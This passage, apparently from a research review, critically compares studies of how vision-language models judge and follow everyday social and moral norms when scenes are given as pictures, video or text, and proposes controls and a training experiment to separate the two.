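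*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests how models act rather than how they judge actions. It has 550 scenarios in a simulated world, 50 for each of eleven everyday tasks. In each scenario, the model receives a first-person picture and an ordinary goal, such as reaching a bin across the road, and chooses a sequence of actions. It can reach the goal either by following a norm, such as using the crosswalk, or by breaking it. The instructions don't mention the norm, and the researchers score only the actions, not any explanation the model gives.

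Without being told the relevant norm, three recent models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) reached the goal in 67.4% of trials and followed the norm in 24.7%. Telling them the norm raised the second figure to 63.8%, so they were often able to follow it but seldom did so unprompted.

To see whether training could help, the researchers built NormPredictor, a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL that writes a short cue for the planner. They trained it on 1,100 generated first-person pictures, 100 for each of the eleven tasks. For each picture, GPT-5.4 was given the relevant norm and wrote two sentences describing the scene and the norm. The researchers screened the results by hand. They froze the vision encoder and the connector and trained a small number of added parameters in the language model.

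The planner in the following comparison is always Gemini 3 Pro, which had no extra training and could always see the scene.

| What the planner received besides the picture and the goal | Goal reached | Norm kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| NormPredictor's cue | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| NormPredictor's cue, written without the picture | 31.6% | 36.7% | 15.8% |
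| A broad reminder, such as to follow traffic rules | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Five general norms from a written collection | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| A human-written description of the relevant facts | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The specific rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

The cues more than doubled the share of scenarios in which Gemini kept the norm, but the experiment doesn't show that training on pictures caused the gain. Zhao and colleagues report no text-only version of NormPredictor, and they didn't have the untuned Qwen3-VL write cues for comparison. Some of the gain probably comes from simply reminding Gemini that norms matter. The broad reminder involved no trained model, yet with it Gemini both met the goal and kept the norm in only about 14 fewer scenarios out of 550 than with the cues.

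The version without the picture isn't a text-only control, because NormPredictor still trained on pictures and the researchers removed the picture only when it generated its cue. The drop in performance shows that the trained model uses the picture, but leaves open whether a model needs pictures during training. NormPredictor had also never been given a goal alone, so it may have done badly partly because the input was unfamiliar.

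A proper text-only version would be easy to build. Since the vision encoder and connector were frozen, the researchers could replace each training picture with a description, train the same added parameters, and test both versions on the test pictures. They already had GPT-5.4's descriptions of the scenes, though they would have to remove the norm from each one.

The training scenes covered the same eleven tasks and norms as the test. The training set included none of the test scenarios, and its pictures came from a different generator and showed different places. In one training example, the narrator is lost on a waterfront and wants directions to a place to eat. Two people nearby are talking, and a third stands alone. The corresponding test scenario has the same goal, the same choice of whom to ask and the same norm against interrupting. So the results show that the model can recognize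 a familiar norm in scenes that look different, but not that it can transfer what it learned to new norms.

The test also has a form of leakage, because each of the eleven tasks has its own goal and always the same norm. A planner told to wash its hands, for example, always needs to turn off a running tap. A model trained only on the goals and their rules, without pictures, could learn to supply the right rule every time. Given the specific rule, Gemini kept the norm in 70.4% of scenarios, well above the 50.2% with NormPredictor's cues. The picture-free model would be useless for a twelfth task, but this test wouldn't reveal this weakness. Contrast pairs would reveal it by including, for example, a scenario in which the tap is already off, or one in which the people at the pickup point are leaving instead of queueing.

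General norms retrieved from a large written collection barely helped the planner, while descriptions of the facts helped a great deal. This gives some support to the idea that the difficulty lies in noticing the relevant facts. However, nobody checked whether the retrieved norms were relevant, and some of the descriptions went beyond the facts. The one about a friend's bedroom includes "You need to consider whether you should enter", which comes close to stating the norm. Still, the descriptions helped more than the cues from the picture-trained model, so the results give no evidence that the planner needed anything that words couldn't convey.

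Better recognition of a norm also didn't reliably lead to better conduct. In the bedroom task, NormPredictor's cue named the right norm in 94% of scenarios, but Gemini both followed the norm and reached its goal in only 16%. In a task about respecting a friend's belongings, the cue named the right norm in only 40% of scenarios, but Gemini did both in 64%.

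## How existing models judge the same conduct in pictures and in words

Several groups have tested existing models, without further training, on the same conduct presented once in words and once in pictures. These tests can show whether a model applies the norms it has learned, mostly from text, to what it sees. If models judged pictured cases as well as written ones, training them on pictures paired with text would add little.

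The studies provide much less evidence about what causes a gap. The picture may leave out facts that the text contains, in which case training on pictures wouldn't help, because the missing facts aren't in them. The model may also miss something in the picture, or it may recognize everything relevant and still not connect it with the norm.

### Stories redrawn as comic strips

Chowdhury and colleagues at the University of Otago made the most direct comparison on everyday norms. They used six versions of a story for each of five norms. In two versions, someone keeps the norm, and a bystander either praises them or doesn't. In three, someone breaks it and gets no reaction, gentle advice or a scolding. In the sixth, a bystander scolds both the offender and the people who stood by and did nothing. GPT-4o wrote the 30 stories, each about 100 words long, then split each one into four written scenes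 and drew them as a comic strip.

Five models answered eight questions about each story and each strip. Two questions asked what the norm was and whom it applied to. The other six were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the norm was broken at the beginning and whether anyone scolded the offender. The models were GPT-4o (released in May 2024), Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024), Qwen2.5-VL (January 2025), and InternVL3 and Llama 4 Maverick (both April 2025).

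On average, the models answered 95.33% of the questions correctly for the stories and 83.58% for the strips. GPT-4o dropped from 98.75% on the stories to 92.5% on the strips, Qwen2.5-VL from 97.5% to 85.41%, and Llama 4 Maverick from 92% to 76.66%. These averages correspond to 56 errors on the stories and 197 on the strips, out of 1,200 answers per format across the five models.

Some of the extra errors must come from the drawing. In one story, James watches Emma drop a cup in a park bin and offers "a meaningful gesture of praise". The strip has to show a particular gesture, perhaps a raised thumb, which the viewer then has to interpret. The models did badly on strips that included praise, and Chowdhury and colleagues suspect the models couldn't identify it. They also think the strips may have depicted the offer of a seat poorly. A few strips about scolding could equally well tell a story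 about politeness.

The answer key makes this problem worse. Two of the authors read the stories and agreed on the right answers, and the researchers apparently used the same key to mark answers about the strips. A model that accurately described a misleading strip would therefore lose marks.

The two outside readers matched the answer key on about 96% of the questions about the strips, far more than the models did. This may mean that most of the gap is due to the models, but the same two people also answered the questions about the stories. If they read the stories first, they already knew what each strip was meant to show. Neither of them covered the seat-offering norm, which Chowdhury and colleagues consider the hardest for the models to understand from pictures.

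The two tests also differed in procedure. The model answered questions about a written story directly, but for a strip it first had to write out the story as it understood it and then answer from that version. A misreading at that stage could make several answers wrong. Two of the questions, whether the norm was kept at the beginning and whether it was broken, are also opposites, so one mistake about the conduct will usually make both answers wrong.

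The scores are less impressive than they look. Based on what each version of the story contains, the right answer to the yes-or-no questions is "no" in 25 of 36 cases, so a model that always answered "no" would score 69% on them. Most of the questions are about how bystanders react, and only the mirror-image pair requires a norm judgement in the strict sense.

Chowdhury and colleagues report that the difference between stories and strips is highly significant, but they treated the 150 combinations of model and story as independent in their test. All five models saw the same 30 strips, so one bad drawing could lower five scores at once. The gap is probably real for these strips, but it is uncertain how far it would hold for better drawings or for photographs.

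GPT-4o might also have had an advantage on strips it had drawn itself. To check, the researchers had another image generator, Seedream 4.0, redraw the six littering stories, and GPT-4o still did best. They conclude that this rules out bias, but six strips are a small sample for such a firm conclusion.

GPT-4o had written out the four scenes before drawing them, so the researchers could easily have given the models these written scenes as a third kind of input. A drop from the story to the written scenes would have measured what the adaptation lost. Any further drop from the written scenes to the strip would have come from the drawing or from the models' use of it.

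### Separating added context from seeing

The test in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* does have a middle condition. The researchers call it the Moral Dilemma Simulation. It generates dilemmas in which a character has to decide whether to act, and it presents each dilemma in three modes:

- In text mode, the model reads a short description of the dilemma.
- In image mode, it receives a picture in the style of a simple video game, which shows the characters and also contains the written description.
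- In caption mode, it first describes that picture in detail and copies out the writing in it. It then answers from these two texts, without the picture.

Let $e$ be any effect that the researchers measure, such as how much less willing a model is to act when it would have to harm someone. The total difference between words and pictures then splits into two parts:

$$e_{\text{image}} - e_{\text{text}} = (e_{\text{caption}} - e_{\text{text}}) + (e_{\text{image}} - e_{\text{caption}}).$$

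The first bracket measures the effect of added context, because a caption mentions many details of the scene that the short description leaves out. The second is meant to measure the effect of seeing the picture, because the caption should contain the same information.

The researchers tested LLaVA-1.6 34B (January 2024), GPT-4o mini (July 2024), Llama 3.2 90B (September 2024), Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025), and the 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL (October 2025).

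One experiment varied only the number of lives at stake. In one of its nine dilemmas, a driver whose brakes have failed is heading for six people and could turn and kill three others instead. The ratio of lives saved to lives lost ranged from 1:10 to 10:1. In text mode, Llama 3.2 chose to act about 10% of the time at the worst ratio and 60% at the best. In caption mode, most models behaved much as they did in text mode. In image mode, Llama's rate stayed between 30% and 35% whatever the ratio. GPT-4o mini and the smaller Qwen model also became less sensitive to the ratio. The larger Qwen model's sensitivity changed less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash remained about as sensitive as it was in text mode.

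Llama's answers changed with the numbers when the dilemma was in text but not when the same dilemma was a picture, and this inconsistency counts against it. Ignoring the ratio is not necessarily wrong, since someone who holds that it is always wrong to kill one person to save others should ignore it. Llama's steady rate of about a third needn't mean that it was guessing. The researchers set the models to give their most probable answer every time, so the same rate would result if Llama chose to act in some dilemmas and not in others, regardless of the numbers.

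On other measures, part of the shift had already happened in caption mode. In text mode, Llama was less willing to act if it had to harm someone as a means to an end, with an effect of −0.42 on a scale where zero means no influence. The effect was −0.24 in caption mode and +0.06 in image mode, so added context accounts for 0.18 of the total change of 0.48 and the switch to the picture for 0.30. For LLaVA, the effect of acting for its own benefit went from −0.17 in text mode to −0.05 in caption mode and +0.46 in image mode, so most of that shift came with the picture.

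Two findings about characters seem to conflict. When the researchers varied one characteristic at a time, the models' preferences between kinds of character, such as humans over animals or the young over the old, shrank towards zero in image mode. But when they varied several at once in the trolley problem, the characters' share of influence on the smaller Qwen model's decisions rose from 58% in caption mode to 95% in image mode, while the numbers' share fell from about 22% to under 5%. Both findings may hold because these percentages are shares of a total, so the characters' share grows when the numbers lose influence, even if the characters' own influence is weak.

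### What could explain the shift

The picture contains the written dilemma, so in image mode the model has to read a paragraph as well as interpret the scene. The flattening could therefore come from receiving the words through the vision encoder rather than from the drawn characters. Two controls would separate these possibilities. One would show the written dilemma on a blank background, and the other would show the scene without the writing and supply the description as ordinary text.

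Illegible writing can't explain the results of the experiment on numbers of lives. When the researchers asked the models to copy out the writing, the copies in this experiment were 95% to nearly 100% similar to the original. The smaller Qwen model copied most accurately, at 99.92%, but its responses still flattened. Similarity is a weak check on numbers, though. In one dilemma, a policy would prevent 7 deaths and might cause 70, and a copy that dropped the zero would still be over 99% similar. The better evidence is that most models responded sensibly to the numbers in caption mode, where they worked from their own copies.

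The check is less reassuring for the trolley experiment with several characteristics, where similarity was 84% for Llama and 67% for GPT-4o mini, partly because the models sometimes refused to copy the text. In those cases the researchers put the correct text into caption mode, an advantage the models didn't have in image mode.

The researchers' main explanation is that safety training covers mostly text, so pictures bypass it. They also suggest that striking visual details push a model towards a quick reaction, as vivid scenes are thought to do in people.

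The first explanation has some support from outside the study. Xu, Pang and colleagues found the same kind of failure when models refused to describe guns from captions but not from pictures. The evidence within the study is weaker than the researchers suggest. Gemini refused only about 1% of the time to begin with, though they call its refusal rate in text and caption modes high and cite its fall to almost nothing in image mode. The rate fell from 1.06% in text mode to 0.51% in image mode in the larger set of dilemmas, and from 0.55% to 0.06% in the trolley experiment. Gemini's response to the numbers also flattened less than any other model's, so the loss of refusals did not go together with the flattening.

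LLaVA also fits this explanation poorly. It changed the most, from acting about 10% of the time in text mode to nearly always in image mode. The researchers interpret this as pictures bypassing its safety training, but they had included LLaVA as an example of a capable model with little such training. Llama fits poorly for the opposite reason. According to its developer, its training included examples meant to make it resist harmful pictures, yet its responses still flattened. Those examples probably concerned attacks and dangerous requests, so they may not have applied to dilemmas.

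It is also unclear why safety training would cause a model to prefer saving ten people to saving one, since a model can make that choice by comparing two numbers. Safety training more plausibly explains the models' reluctance to harm someone as a means or to act for their own benefit, because developers do train models to avoid such choices.

Another possible explanation is that image mode requires the model to do too much at once. The researchers required a bare yes or no in every mode, so in image mode the model has to find the text, read it, compare the numbers and decide before it produces its first word. In caption mode, it has already written out the dilemma, after being told to describe the consequences and the moral conflict. So the difference between the two modes, which is supposed to isolate the effect of seeing, also includes the benefit of working through the problem in writing.

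This alternative fits the steadier performance of the larger Qwen model, which can do more computation before it answers. It may also fit Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can reason before answering. It doesn't fit Llama well, because Llama's response to the numbers still flattened even though the model has 90 billion parameters. It would help to have the models copy out the dilemma and then answer with the picture still in view. If the normal response to the numbers came back, seeing the scene would not be the cause. If the response stayed flat, visual distraction would be a much more likely explanation.

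The study also has no human comparison, because it reports no human answers in any of the three modes. People's verdicts can change when a picture is added. In *MM-SCALE*, human ratings shifted in both directions once a picture supplied the setting. People's answers should change less in the Moral Dilemma Simulation, where the facts are supposed to stay the same.

### When the video came first

In both of these studies, the researchers first wrote a story or dilemma that contained everything needed for the answer and then had it drawn, so the picture could at best preserve those facts. Tests that begin with video give the advantage to the visual version instead.

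*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models judge what the person with the camera should do next in first-person videos. In one, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, and the best option is to get to dry ground first instead of stepping straight in to help. The test has 1,853 questions about 1,077 videos. For each question, the model chooses the most appropriate of five actions and then the best justification for it. In a separate task, it marks every acceptable action.

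The models answered under three conditions: with the question alone, with a description of the clip written by Gemini 1.5 Flash, and with frames from the video. The table gives the share of questions on which a model chose both the right action and the right justification. The last two columns give its score for marking the acceptable actions, which is the average of $|A \cap B| / |A \cup B|$, where $A$ is the set of actions the model marked and $B$ is the set people marked. A dash means the figure is not in the paper's main results.

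| Model | Released | Best action: question only | Best action: description | Best action: video | Acceptable actions: description | Acceptable actions: video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | 12.2% | 14.7% | 41.7% | 54.2% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 17.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% | 66.0% | 59.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | – | 23.9% | 36.0% | 61.2% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | 21.2% | 30.7% | 45.3% | 64.0% | 61.1% |
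| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 16.1% | 36.5% | – | 61.0% | – |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 15.0% | 41.5% | – | 65.0% | – |
| People | | – | – | 92.4% | – | 85.1% |

When choosing the best action, every model tested with both the video and the description scored 12 to 27 points higher with the video. Rezaei and colleagues go too far in saying this proves that language is fundamentally limited in conveying things such as spatial relationships and visible emotions. The description came from one fairly weak model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and nobody appears to have checked that it contained the facts needed for the answer. Gemini itself scored 27 points lower with the description than with the video, so the description must have left out or obscured details that the model could use.

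The two reasoning models in the table, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, accept only text. With the same descriptions, o3-mini scored 41.5%, higher than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored with the video. Much of GPT-4o's difficulty with the descriptions was apparently in drawing conclusions from them. Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) had the highest score overall, 53.7% with video, but the main results include no score for it with descriptions. Among OpenAI's small reasoning models, o4-mini (April 2025) scored 50.0% with video, 8.5 points more than o3-mini with descriptions, but it is also a newer model.

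Models score low without video partly because the researchers removed questions that models could answer without seeing anything. In the questions that remain, a guess from the wording tends to be wrong. Choosing the same option every time would score 25.3%, higher than any model in the table scored from the question alone. GPT-4o scored lower than that even with the description.

The last two columns are more relevant to social norms because they cover judgements about which actions are acceptable. Here the video brought no advantage. Three of the four models scored higher with the description, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did equally well with both. This is likely because the researchers created the wrong options by changing key details of the scene. A model therefore has to know exactly which scene it is in to pick the single best action, but a rough idea of the situation may be enough to judge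 which actions are acceptable.

Rezaei and colleagues also read the written reasoning of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 100 questions to find out why the models fail. They attributed more than 70% of the errors to faulty reasoning about norms and fewer than 25% to faulty perception. If this is right, showing a model more pictures would help less than teaching it which norm matters most. But written reasoning mainly shows what a model detected. If the model missed a worried expression, its reasoning wouldn't mention the expression, and the error would look like faulty reasoning about norms.

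### Television scenes in two languages

*VIDEONORMS* (Varimalla, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares dialogue with pictures using 15-second clips from four American and four Chinese television shows. The model gets a norm, such as how to greet a new colleague, and judges whether the people in the clip follow or break it. Gemini 2.0 Pro drafted the norms and labels, and three people from the relevant culture reviewed each one. The test uses the 542 cases on which the reviewers agreed.

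The researchers tested seven openly available models: LLaVA-NeXT-Video (April 2024), LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL (both August 2024), Qwen2.5-VL (January 2025), InternVL3 and VideoChat-R1 (both April 2025), and InternVL3.5 (August 2025). They compared the kinds of input on only one model, the 8-billion-parameter InternVL3.5. The scores below are macro F1, which averages a model's success on kept and broken norms so that the more common label doesn't dominate. The bottom row was recalculated from the balance of labels.

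| Input | American clips | Chinese clips |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 69.4 | 42.5 |
| Video only | 55.6 | 61.5 |
| Both | 71.5 | 56.4 |
| Always answering "kept" | 38.9 | 45.3 |

For the American clips, adding the video to the transcript raised the score by only about two points, a gain that Varimalla and colleagues report as statistically significant. For the Chinese clips, the video alone scored highest, and the transcript alone scored lower than a model that ignores its input and always answers "kept". The researchers speculate that the Chinese transcripts were poorer, or that Chinese speakers convey more through gesture, gaze and posture.

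Subtitles are another possible explanation. Chinese television usually prints them on the picture, so if the clips kept them, the model with "video only" could read the dialogue too. The researchers asked the model to cite what people said as evidence for its verdict, and had GPT-5 grade that evidence from 1 to 5. Without a transcript, the model averaged 1.70 on the American clips and 2.41 on the Chinese ones, which fits this explanation. The result for the Chinese clips may therefore depend more on written words than it seems to.

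The seven models as a group were worse at citing gestures and expressions than at citing speech. This agrees with the Otago result that models handle the verbal side of a social scene better than the visual side. Larger models did not reliably do better. The 14-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5 scored slightly below the 8-billion version in both cultures, although the difference was within the margin of error.

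Together, the studies of comic strips, dilemmas and videos suggest that models often do better with the original material than with a version converted from it. They did better with text when researchers drew pictures from a story, and usually did better with video when a machine summarized the video. In Yerukola and colleagues' study, which made pictures from written prompts, GPT-5.2's score rose from 22.7% to 45.3% when the prompt replaced the picture. The same bias would affect a comparison of training materials. It favoured the photographs in Zhu and colleagues' study, and it would favour captions if the drawings were made from them.

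### How current the results are

The newest model in the Otago study dates from April 2025, and the newest in the Moral Dilemma Simulation from October 2025. Yerukola and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, both released in December 2025. Zhao and colleagues used more recent models, but they measured whether the models followed norms, not how they judged conduct. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how models released since July 2026 judge conduct in pictures and in words.

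The older results are mixed on whether the gap is closing. In the Otago study, the strongest model lost 6 points on the comic strips and the weakest lost 15, which suggests the gap shrinks as models improve. But GPT-5.2, one of the newest models in any of these comparisons, still doubled its score when a description replaced the picture.

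## Why norm understanding is hard to test

Every comparison of pictures and text depends on a test of norm understanding, and a model can pass most such tests for the wrong reasons. It may reach the right verdict without using the picture, or because it favours the most common answer. People may also disagree about the right verdict, and a model that judges conduct well may still act badly. Researchers have found partial remedies for these problems, but none of the training experiments described so far combines them.

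### Right verdicts from the wrong evidence

A model can tell from words alone that it is wrong to pressure someone to drink from an opened bottle, so a correct verdict doesn't show whether the model used the accompanying picture. The picture matters more when someone accepts an opened bottle from a stranger. This sounds risky, but people found it unobjectionable when the picture showed a concerned older adult helping an overheated person in a public place.

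Both examples come from *MM-SCALE*, a test of whether models base their verdicts on the same evidence as people. It has 8,444 machine-generated pictures, each paired with several written actions, for a total of 21,977 actions. Usually three people rated how acceptable each action was in the pictured setting, from 1 to 5, and recorded what they had based their rating on. They named the picture for 47% of the actions, the text for 18% and both for 35%.

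The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All six scored between 0.93 and 0.95 on a measure of how well a model's ranking of actions matches people's, where 1 is perfect. But when the researchers took pairs of actions under the same picture, with average human ratings at least one point apart, the models rated the more acceptable action higher in only 53% to 62% of pairs. Random guessing would get 50%.

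The ranking measure explains much of the contrast. It is called normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), and it gives more weight to actions near the top of the list. In a common version, if $r_i$ is the human rating of the action that the model ranks in place $i$,

$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_i r_i / \log_2(i+1)}{\sum_i r^*_i / \log_2(i+1)},$$

where $r^*_i$ are the same ratings in the best order. For two actions with ratings of 4 and 2, the right order scores 1 and the wrong order still scores 0.86, so tossing a coin would average 0.93. The researchers may have used another version, but a score of 0.94 on such short lists is weak evidence that a model can order actions correctly.

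People did better at ordering the pairs. One annotator's ratings matched the order given by the other two 71.8% of the time, or 79.9% after the researchers excluded the actions with the most disagreement. However, people rated all the actions for a picture one after another and could compare them, while the models received one action at a time. The models also had to give whole numbers, and a tie counted as half right. When Gemini reasoned step by step, the share of its ratings in its two most-used categories rose from 67% to 83%, which produces many ties. Asking models to compare two actions directly would show how much of the gap comes from the rating method.

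The researchers also had GPT-4o label whether the verdict in each model's written explanation depended on the text, the picture, both or nothing specific. In cases where people had relied at least partly on the picture, 54% to 79% of the models' explanations depended only on the text or on nothing specific. The models often described the picture accurately but based their verdicts on the written action. These figures are approximate, because GPT-4o's labels matched human labels on only 71.5% of the 200 explanations that people checked.

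As a further check, when an explanation relied on the picture, the researchers replaced the picture with a grey patch and asked for a new rating. The rating changed in 31% to 44% of cases, depending on the model, although they write that this "rarely" changed the verdict. When an explanation relied on the text, they replaced the text with a placeholder, and the rating changed in 49% to 66% of cases. The larger effect is unsurprising, because without the text there is no action left to judge. An unchanged rating doesn't prove that a model ignored the picture, since the picture may have confirmed what the words already suggested.

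People's reports of what decided their rating may be unreliable too. The researchers compared the ratings with older verdicts on the same actions without pictures, and found that ratings had shifted about as often where people credited the text as where they credited the picture. It would be better to have one group rate each action with the picture and another rate it without. The difference between the groups would measure how much the picture matters, without relying on what people say influenced them.

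Another remedy is to use pictures that contradict the patterns a model has learned. Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, wrote 4,698 questions about pictures of things like a black banana or a floating piano. The best model answered about 60% correctly, compared with 96.04% for people. None of the questions was about norms, but the method would be easy to apply to them. A picture could show a man reading at the wheel of a car that is up on a garage lift. A model that relied on learned patterns instead of the picture's details would wrongly judge his reading to be bad conduct.

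### Surface cues and pair scoring

A model can also use the picture but respond to the wrong detail. It might call any scene with chopsticks respectful, whatever people are doing with them. Contrast pairs reveal this error because the chopsticks appear in both pictures and only their use differs.

Yerukola and colleagues built their test from 3,272 pairs of pictures covering 16 countries. A model receives one picture at a time with the country's name and labels the behaviour as culturally meaningful, offensive or neutral. It gets credit for a pair only if it labels both pictures correctly. The two correct labels always differ, so a model that gives the same answer every time scores zero.

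Guessing is less rewarding on pairs than on single pictures. Let $m$, $o$ and $n$ be the probabilities with which a guesser answers "meaningful", "offensive" and "neutral". Given the shares of the three kinds of pair in the test, the chance of getting a pair right is

$$P = 0.637\,mn + 0.217\,on + 0.146\,mo.$$

The following table gives the results for four ways of guessing, calculated from the published shares.

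| Way of guessing | Single pictures right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Always "neutral" | 42.7% | 0% |
| Any of the three labels, with equal probability | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| Each label as often as it occurs in the test | 36.8% | 13.4% |
| "Meaningful" or "neutral", by coin toss | 40.9% | 15.9% |

One of the 21 models that Yerukola and colleagues tested, PaliGemma 2, got no pairs right. Its other scores match those of a model that calls every picture meaningful, which is correct for 39.1% of single pictures. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, got 25.3% of the pairs right. The twelve models in the main results averaged 18.5%, less than three points above the coin-toss score in the bottom row.

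But this poor result only partly reflects how well models tell good conduct from bad. Only 14.6% of the pairs are contrast pairs in the strict sense, with one picture that follows a norm and one that breaks it. In another 63.7%, one picture shows a meaningful custom and the other shows something neutral, and both are acceptable. A model could correctly judge that neither picture would offend anyone and still be marked wrong because it distinguished "meaningful" from "neutral" differently from the annotators.

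The results for offensive behaviour are more relevant, but also poor. On F1, which penalizes both missed offences and false alarms, Gemini 3 Flash scored 53.8 out of 100 and GPT-5.2 scored 17.9. A model that called every picture offensive would score 30.8.

Most of the pairs also differ in more than the behaviour. For 65.2% of them, an image generator made the two pictures separately from two prompts, so the people and the background may differ. Another 27.6% consist of a generated picture and an edited copy, which keeps nearly everything except the behaviour the same. The three models with the highest pair scores all did worse on edited pictures than on separately generated ones. They may have relied on incidental differences between the separately generated pictures, or the edits may have been hard to see.

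### What fine-tuning on the pictures taught

Yerukola and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 64,288 generated pictures, each with an explanation by GPT-4o of what the picture shows and how it relates to local norms. The share of pairs the models got correct rose from 14.9% to 27.7% for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL and from 19.6% to 26.7% for the 8-billion-parameter version.

They report no text-only training, so the gains don't show that the pictures were necessary. A text-only control would be easy to add, because each picture came from a written prompt that could replace it in training.

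The models may have learned more about how to use the three labels than about norms. In the smaller model, F1 for neutral pictures rose from 41.3 to 62.6, while F1 for meaningful ones hardly changed. The most successful training mix was 35% meaningful, 15% offensive and 50% neutral, which is fairly close to the balance of the test. F1 for offensive behaviour rose from 12.1 to 29.8, but labelling every picture offensive would score slightly higher.

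Another experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers had kept the test's norms out of the training data. To see how much including them would help, they trained both models on new pictures of those norms. The smaller model got 23.9% of pairs right, compared with 23.2% after training on a similar amount of material about other norms. For the larger model, the figures were 26.7% and 24.5%. If the training had mainly taught norms, practice on the tested ones should have helped much more. Yerukola and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge of particular norms did not hold the models back. Another possibility is that this kind of training teaches those norms poorly.

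### Disputed answers

A test needs an answer key, but people often disagree about conduct. Adults showed only moderate agreement even about a comic strip drawn to teach clear lessons. Researchers usually drop disputed cases. Yerukola and colleagues had three people from the relevant country label each of 8,456 candidate pairs and kept about 39%. They rejected pairs that had no majority verdict, had pictures that didn't match their descriptions, or showed two different norms.

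This makes the answer key cleaner, but it also removes cases where a model's judgment might matter most. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models with people on detailed written dilemmas from real life. The models agreed with people where people largely agreed with one another. On divisive dilemmas, they did not reflect the range of human opinion and relied on a narrower set of values. Prompting them to consider more values substantially reduced the difference.

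Scoring against the majority verdict would hide this failure. If 60% of people consider an act fine and 40% consider it wrong, a model that calls it fine with complete certainty gets full marks. Researchers could instead compare the model's probabilities with the split among people. If a share $h_v$ of people choose verdict $v$ and the model gives it probability $p_v$, the penalty

$$-\sum_v h_v \log p_v$$

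is smallest when the model's probabilities match the human shares, and it becomes very large for a model that is certain about a divided question. The method needs more than three annotators per case, because three people can't give a good estimate of a 60–40 split.

Cultural differences also make it unclear whose opinions should count. *MM-SCALE* used annotators from the United States and the United Kingdom, so a model could lose marks for a verdict that most people in Japan would share. Yerukola and colleagues avoided this by recruiting annotators in each country. They report that models perform worst on countries outside the West, and 17 of their 21 models scored below their own average on India and on Kenya. But 15 also scored below their average on the United States, and Egypt was among the easier countries. The American figures are also imprecise because they come from only 92 pairs,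 which gives a model that scores 20% a margin of error of about eight points either way.

Better scoring can't solve every difficulty in testing norm understanding, because morality varies across cultures and areas of life. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026) call this the problem of pluralism in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature*. They suggest that developing tests for particular cultures may take a global initiative. Even with such tests, somebody would have to decide which culture's test applies to a model that serves users everywhere.

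### Judging without acting

Haas and colleagues also distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model could perform well by reproducing patterns from its training data, which they call the facsimile problem. This is a particular concern with everyday norms because people write about them so often.

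One of their remedies is to write questions that a model can't have seen before. The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author, describes another in an interview with UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, which is to change details of a case and see whether the verdict changes when it should. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not when the lie protects a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. For a picture of a queue, a similar test would move someone from the back to the front, and separately change the colour of her coat.

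Tests should also vary the format of the question. Haas and colleagues cite a case in which models gave opposite answers to the same questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or answer briefly in their own words. Most of the picture tests covered so far use a fixed list of answers, so their results might not hold for open questions.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) mainly measures stability, meaning whether a model picks out the same moral features of a case after changes that shouldn't matter. This avoids having another language model grade the answers, which would be circular because that model's own moral judgment is unproven. But a model that always gives the same answer would be perfectly stable, so the method also needs contrast pairs, in which the answer should change.

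Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, define moral competence more ambitiously, as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. They criticize tests that highlight the morally relevant features of a case and ask only for a verdict. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, similarly complain that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether models can match human judgments.

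Kilov and colleagues propose an alternative that tests whether a model can identify the relevant features, weigh them, connect them to moral reasons, reach a coherent judgment and recognize when it lacks information. The last skill is especially useful for pictures. If a photograph shows a man taking a bicycle from a rack, a good answer is that the photograph doesn't show whether the bicycle is his. A test that allows only the answers "acceptable" and "unacceptable" would reward a guess.

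All five skills are still forms of judgement, so even a full score would not show that a model follows norms. The question in a judgement test also tells the model what to notice. Asking whether it is acceptable to walk past a boy struggling with his plate points out the boy, but a robot ordered to fetch a salad has to notice him unprompted and give up some time to help. In the simulated tasks of Zhao and colleagues, models followed the relevant norm far more often when they were told it, so a lack of ability explains only part of their failures.

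Zhao and colleagues did not report whether the same models would have judged the same conduct correctly. To find out, researchers could use each scene in two separate sessions. In one, the model gets only a goal and chooses its actions. In the other, it judges the possible courses of action. The sessions have to be separate because asking about the norm would also remind the model to follow it. The most informative figure would be how often a model breaks a norm in scenes where it judges the breach to be wrong.

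### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could test whether pictures teach norms better than words by fine-tuning four copies of the same vision-language model. Each copy would learn from the same scenes and verdicts, and only the material accompanying each verdict would differ.

| Training condition | Material for each scene | What it would help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Act sentence | A neutral sentence such as "He puts salad on the other boy's plate" | How much the model learns from the act alone |
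| Scene description | The sentence and a full written account of the scene | Whether facts about the setting help |
| Matched picture | The sentence and a picture of the scene | Whether the visual form helps, when compared with the description |
| Mismatched picture | The sentence and a picture of some other scene | Whether training with any pictures at all changes the model |
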